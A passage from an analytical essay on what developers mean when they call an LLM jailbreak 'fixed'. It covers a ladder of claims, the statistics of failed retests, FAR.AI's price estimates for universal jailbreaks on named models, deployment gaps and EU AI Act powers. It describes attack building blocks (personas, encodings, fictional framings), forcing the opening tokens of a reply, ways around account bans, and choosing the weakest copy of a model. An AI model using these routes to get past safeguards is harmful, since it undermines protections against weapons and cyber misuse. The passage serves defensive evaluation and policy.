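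The definitions don't work for jailbreaks because they depend on the flaw being in a specific place. CERT/CC advises programmers to look for other ways an attacker could reach the same faulty code, since a report often describes only one. Correcting that code blocks all of them. A jailbreak has no equivalent piece of code to correct. The weights that let a model play a character who has no rules also let it write fiction, so a developer can't just delete them.

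Souppaya and Scarfone (2022) point out in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, a US government guide, that only a patch or an upgrade can completely eliminate a flaw without removing functionality. By contrast, jailbreak fixes tend to leave some attacks working and block some harmless requests that used to succeed. The guide also lists avoidance, which means removing what the attacker needs, for example by uninstalling the software. The closest equivalents for jailbreaks are removing prefill from an API and taking a model offline, which are the most dependable ways to stop a jailbreak on a hosted service.

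Ordinary software patches aren't permanent either. According to *Enumerating Action Priority*, part of a guide to ranking software flaws, a team can fix a flaw in a specific system but can't treat it as gone from its whole computing environment. The team can search for the vulnerable version of the software, though, while somebody has to test for a jailbreak to find out whether it has returned.

### Five claims

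A developer that calls a jailbreak fixed could be making any of these claims, which run from weakest to strongest:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The reported prompt is blocked | Many reruns of the exact conversation on the deployment in the report | A few typing errors get past the fix |
| Variants of the prompt are blocked | New variants from people who haven't seen the training examples, plus harmless requests in the same form | A different technique gets the same answers |
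| Nobody can get the harmful result at a reasonable cost | Skilled attackers who may use any method, with a record of their time and spending | Another copy of the model has no filter |
| This is true in every deployment | A complete list of versions, hosts and interfaces, with tests on each | The next version lacks the fix |
| It stays true in later versions | The same tests on every release and after every filter change | The developer stops testing |

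Each claim includes the ones above it, but a developer can mix them, for example by blocking one exact prompt on every service it runs. A useful statement therefore has to specify what the developer blocked and where. Anthropic's figure of 99% for its June classifier is reasonably clear about what was blocked, since it refers to one specific technique. Anthropic reportedly described Kuszmar's reports as "resolved", which doesn't specify what was blocked or where.

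The strongest claim isn't always worth pursuing. If a jailbreak gets a model to say something rude, blocking the reported prompt or doing nothing may be enough. A severity level can help a developer decide how much evidence to collect before closing a report.

### How many failed tries are enough

Suppose a fix leaves a jailbreak with a 1% chance of working on each try. If the tries are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once. A fix that stops 99% of tries can therefore still fail against most attackers who spend an afternoon trying.

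But tries often aren't independent. If a model's settings make its answers nearly the same each time, a tester learns little more from 100 repeats of one prompt than from a single try. The 1% may also be an average over different requests. If the jailbreak always works on one request in 100 and never on the rest, repeating a request that failed won't help. A service that bans an account after ten blocked tries cuts the attacker's chance from 63% to just under 10%, unless the attacker opens another account. Attackers who learn from each refusal can succeed more often than the formula predicts.

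When a jailbreak fails in every test, testers still want to know how high its true success rate could be. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99^300, or 4.9%. So after 300 failed tries, testers can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 1%. Statisticians call the shortcut for this the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at roughly 3/n after n tries without a success.

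A developer could run a jailbreak 300 times, see it fail every time, and still have a model on which an attacker with 100 tries would have a 63% chance of success. To be confident that this chance is no more than 5%, the developer would need to show that the jailbreak works on at most about 0.05% of tries, which takes roughly 5,800 tries without a success.

The upper limit also depends on how testers spread their tries. Suppose they write 30 variants, try each one ten times, and all 300 tries fail. If each variant either always works or never does, they have made only 30 independent observations, and the upper limit is about 10%. Testers usually learn more from adding variants than from repeating them. The limit also rises if the judge overlooks successes. If it misses a quarter of them, 300 apparent failures are compatible with a true rate as high as about 1.3%.

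A prompt that gets a safe answer once may still get a harmful one if the reply begins differently. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, gave three open-weight models 100 harmful requests, both plainly and in nine jailbreak formats. For each prompt, they took the 100 most likely first tokens of the reply, forced the model to begin with each one, and sampled 100 continuations of each, for a total of 10,000 answers. Some prompts produced no harmful answers from the most likely first token but often produced them from another. An ordinary user might rarely see replies that begin with those other tokens, but an attacker who can write the start of the reply can choose one.

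Zhou and Wang also found that the attack that worked best before a defense was added didn't necessarily work best afterwards. A retest that includes only the reported jailbreak and its most successful variants can therefore miss the attack that now works best.

### The price of a jailbreak

Counting failed tries can't show that the harmful result has become too expensive to get, because an attacker may switch to another technique. In tests in June and July 2026, FAR.AI directly estimated what an attacker would pay to find a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*).

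Timm and colleagues began with 67 building blocks, such as fictional framings, personas, encodings and follow-up messages. They took most of them from papers, code repositories and online forums, but adapted them because they expected developers to have blocked exact copies of widely shared prompts. The blocks can form more than 100 million attacks. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced tester put together.

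The researchers tested the attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber. Half were openly malicious, and the other half asked for technical details that have little legitimate use. To save money, the researchers tried each attack on eight requests per area, then on 24 others, and then on all 72, continuing after each of the first two stages only if at least half the attempts succeeded. Definitions of "universal" vary, and here an attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one area.

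An answer counted as a successful jailbreak only if three automated judges agreed that it complied, addressed the request, and contained at least half of the harmful points on a checklist. People labeled 600 of the answers and found that the judges had counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the successes. The true number of jailbreaks is therefore probably higher than reported.

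| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The gap between the top two rows and the bottom two is too large for judging errors to explain. More than three quarters of the expert's attacks were universal on Grok 4.5, and none was on Fable 5, which the researchers tested about two weeks after it returned with its new classifier. The prices themselves are much less certain. Roughly, Timm and colleagues multiply three numbers:

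cost ≈ price per attempt × attacks tried before one works × attempts needed to test each attack

They also correct for near-duplicates, because ten versions of one trick are a single weakness. Under this formula, a company that halves its API prices also halves the price of a jailbreak, even if its safeguards haven't changed. The price also depends on how it is calculated. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the announcement, gives the price of a cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 as $24, while an appendix to the technical report gives it as $206. The lower figure seems to be total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The higher one includes the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable.

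Timm and colleagues calculated the $14,200 limit with the rule of three. None of the 1,000 random attacks was universal, so the true share of universal attacks is probably below 0.3%, which means an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average to find one. An attacker searching at random has about a 63% chance of finding a jailbreak before reaching that average. The limit is identical for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in all five areas, and for Grok and Gemini on biology. It doesn't rise for an attacker who skips the cheap first stage, although the formula implies that such an attacker would need about 13 times as many queries. The limit is therefore better understood as a common cutoff than as a measurement of any one model.

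The price covers API use by someone who already has FAR.AI's tools, so it leaves out the labor of building them. The tests also didn't check whether the answers were accurate, and they covered only chat, not agents that carry out tasks.

The most important limit is that the researchers left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies. They acknowledge that these can be especially effective against well-defended models, where attacks that don't adapt tend to stop making progress. The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore for a kind of attack that was unlikely to work on them. This may help explain the universal jailbreak that Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attack also had to work on 75% of an area's requests to count, so one that worked on half of them would not appear in the table.

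### A minimal standard

FAR.AI published the leaderboard with its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under version 1.0, no known or easily discoverable attack built from these techniques should reliably get a model to give usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues recommend meeting the standard with several layers of defense, including monitors on the model's reasoning, classifiers on its activations, and independent filters on requests and answers. Developers should also test combinations of techniques, because a model that resists each technique alone may still fail when they are combined.

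A model that fails the standard lacks protections that other companies already use, so its developer can't blame the limits of current science. Passing shows that the model resisted a large family of known techniques and their variants, which is much more than blocking one reported jailbreak. But an attacker who adapts may still be able to get the harmful result.

### If full robustness is out of reach

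No developer can test every attack. FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks were about 0.0015% of the combinations that its 67 building blocks allow, and attackers can add new blocks. A model also generates words by probability, so a harmful answer may still have a small chance of appearing after training. Finally, attackers can study the finished defense, and they need only one method that gets through it.

Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, found this kind of argument convincing for most of a decade. He said in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that he now thinks defenders have the advantage in one important case, stopping models from giving detailed help with a harmful project over many messages. An attacker can fool an image classifier with a change too small to see, because one wrong label is enough. But an attacker who wants a weapon plan needs a model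 that understands the goal and keeps helping for thousands of tokens, while monitors look for signs of it. Gleave estimates that a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's best safeguards, whereas FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours for an open-weight model.

On this view, developers can leave jailbreaks possible as long as most attackers lack the money, skill or time to carry them out, or won't risk getting caught. Buyers accept the same reasoning for safes, which manufacturers rate by how many minutes they resist a burglar with tools.

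The reply is persuasive for long projects but less so for short ones. Gleave himself is pessimistic about requests that serve both attack and defense, especially in programming, where malicious code can look like ordinary system software. The comparison with safes also fails once somebody publishes a jailbreak. Every burglar has to drill a safe again, but other attackers can reuse a published jailbreak that took an expert weeks to develop. A claim about how much effort a jailbreak takes therefore holds only until the technique leaks, and the developer needs to be able to respond quickly when it does.

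It also matters whose budget counts as reasonable. A $14,200 cost would probably stop a bored teenager but not a criminal group that expects to make more than that from one attack. Account bans add less to the cost than one might expect. Anthropic blocks accounts based in China, yet Gleave said that everyone he knows there has a Claude account, because resellers make bans cheap to get around. He suggests requiring a minimum deposit, which would make it more expensive to keep opening new accounts but wouldn't require users to prove who they are.

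Google has argued that reporting programs are the wrong answer to jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, arguing that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both can be right, because they are describing different kinds of fix. Peng's experiments showed that a developer can quickly block most variants of a jailbreak it has seen. Making the harmful result hard to reach by any route takes much longer. Timm and colleagues attribute the best safeguards they tested to more than a year of repeated improvement. Google's argument is a reason to expect slow progress on overall robustness, but it doesn't justify leaving a reported jailbreak unblocked in the meantime.

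### The copy an attacker would choose

A low success rate on the main service can coexist with a high one elsewhere. Suppose that 70% of the use of Alder, the invented model, is on the developer's newest version, where a jailbreak works 1% of the time. Another 20% is on a pinned version at a cloud company, where it works 40% of the time, and the last 10% is on downloaded copies, where it works 60% of the time. The average, weighted by use, is

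0.7 × 1% + 0.2 × 40% + 0.1 × 60% = 14.7%.

This average is misleading for a jailbreak, because an attacker can choose the copy that works 60% of the time. With two independent tries on that copy, the attacker has an 84% chance of succeeding at least once. The average would be useful for a failure that people run into by accident, since it estimates how often the failure happens.

The average can also improve without attacks becoming harder. If most users of the downloaded copies moved to the newest version and the copies' share fell from 10% to 1%, the average would drop to about 9.4%, but an attacker could still use a copy on which the attack succeeds 60% of the time. A developer that claims a fix in every deployment should therefore report the worst result as well as the average.

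GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers report on their safeguards for each major deployment configuration, not once per model, along with the rate of false refusals. Anthropic could have noticed through such a report that its contractors' platforms had no biology classifiers, but only if it had included those platforms. FAR.AI's prices don't cover other deployments either, because its researchers accessed each model only through the developer's own API.

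Even if Anthropic blocked a technique on every copy of Fable 5, an attacker could spend $58 on a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 instead. How much this matters depends on whether Grok 4.5, the less capable model, can do the attacker's task. If only the most capable model can do it, security depends on that model's own safeguards. Otherwise, FAR.AI is right that security depends on the weakest models within the attacker's reach.

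A developer can't test whether a fix will work in a version that doesn't exist yet, but it can show that it keeps a regression test set, runs it before each release, and has delayed a release that failed. Results for a single area can move in the opposite direction from the rest. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal on biology for Grok 4.3, and none were for its successor, Grok 4.5. In each of the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. xAI could truthfully have announced a major improvement in biology while the model as a whole remained just as easy to misuse.

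A claim that a jailbreak is fixed should also give the date of the tests. For example, a developer could report that on October 20, testers made 6,000 attempts with 600 new variants on four named deployments, that none succeeded under a stated rule for what counts as success, and that false refusals rose from 2% to 3%. A reader in December would know what the developer had found and what might have changed since.

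### What the European Commission can demand

So far, developers have mostly decided which of these claims to make, but in the European Union a regulator can demand more. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose what it calls systemic risks, for example because the models are very capable. According to the European Commission, these companies must assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity. The Next Web reported that the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026.

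The Commission can start by requesting documentation and information from the provider under *Article 91* of the AI Act, which its AI Act Service Desk publishes online. It can also evaluate the model, and a recital (an explanatory passage in the law) reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya allows independent experts to do this on its behalf. A developer that has announced a fix could therefore have to let outsiders check it.

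The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93* sets out what the Commission may then request from a provider, "where necessary and appropriate":

- measures to comply with the general duties in Articles 53 and 54 of the law;
- measures to mitigate a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about such a risk at EU level;
- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

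The article doesn't mention jailbreaks, and it requires mitigation rather than elimination, which suits jailbreaks because nobody knows how to eliminate them. Most individual jailbreaks would fall well short of a systemic risk at EU level. Oddly, the text applies the condition about a serious concern only to mitigation measures, not to restriction, withdrawal or recall, which are much harsher. But the Commission would probably struggle to show that a recall was necessary if a better classifier would have been enough.

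The Commission's AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with a provider before requesting anything from it. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to take mitigation measures, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter. This process would give a company more opportunity to respond than Anthropic had in June, but it could be too slow for a jailbreak that attackers are already using.

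A company that made a binding commitment only to "fix the jailbreak" could argue that it had kept its promise by blocking the reported prompt. The Commission would have a much better chance of enforcing a commitment that specified the deployments and kinds of attack it covered, the highest acceptable success rate, and how long the company must keep testing.

The powers to withdraw and recall a model come from the law on physical products, where withdrawal generally means stopping further supply and recall means getting back what customers already have. The provider of a hosted model can do both by switching it off for users in the EU. If the model is open-weight, the provider could obey an order to withdraw it but not an order to recall it.
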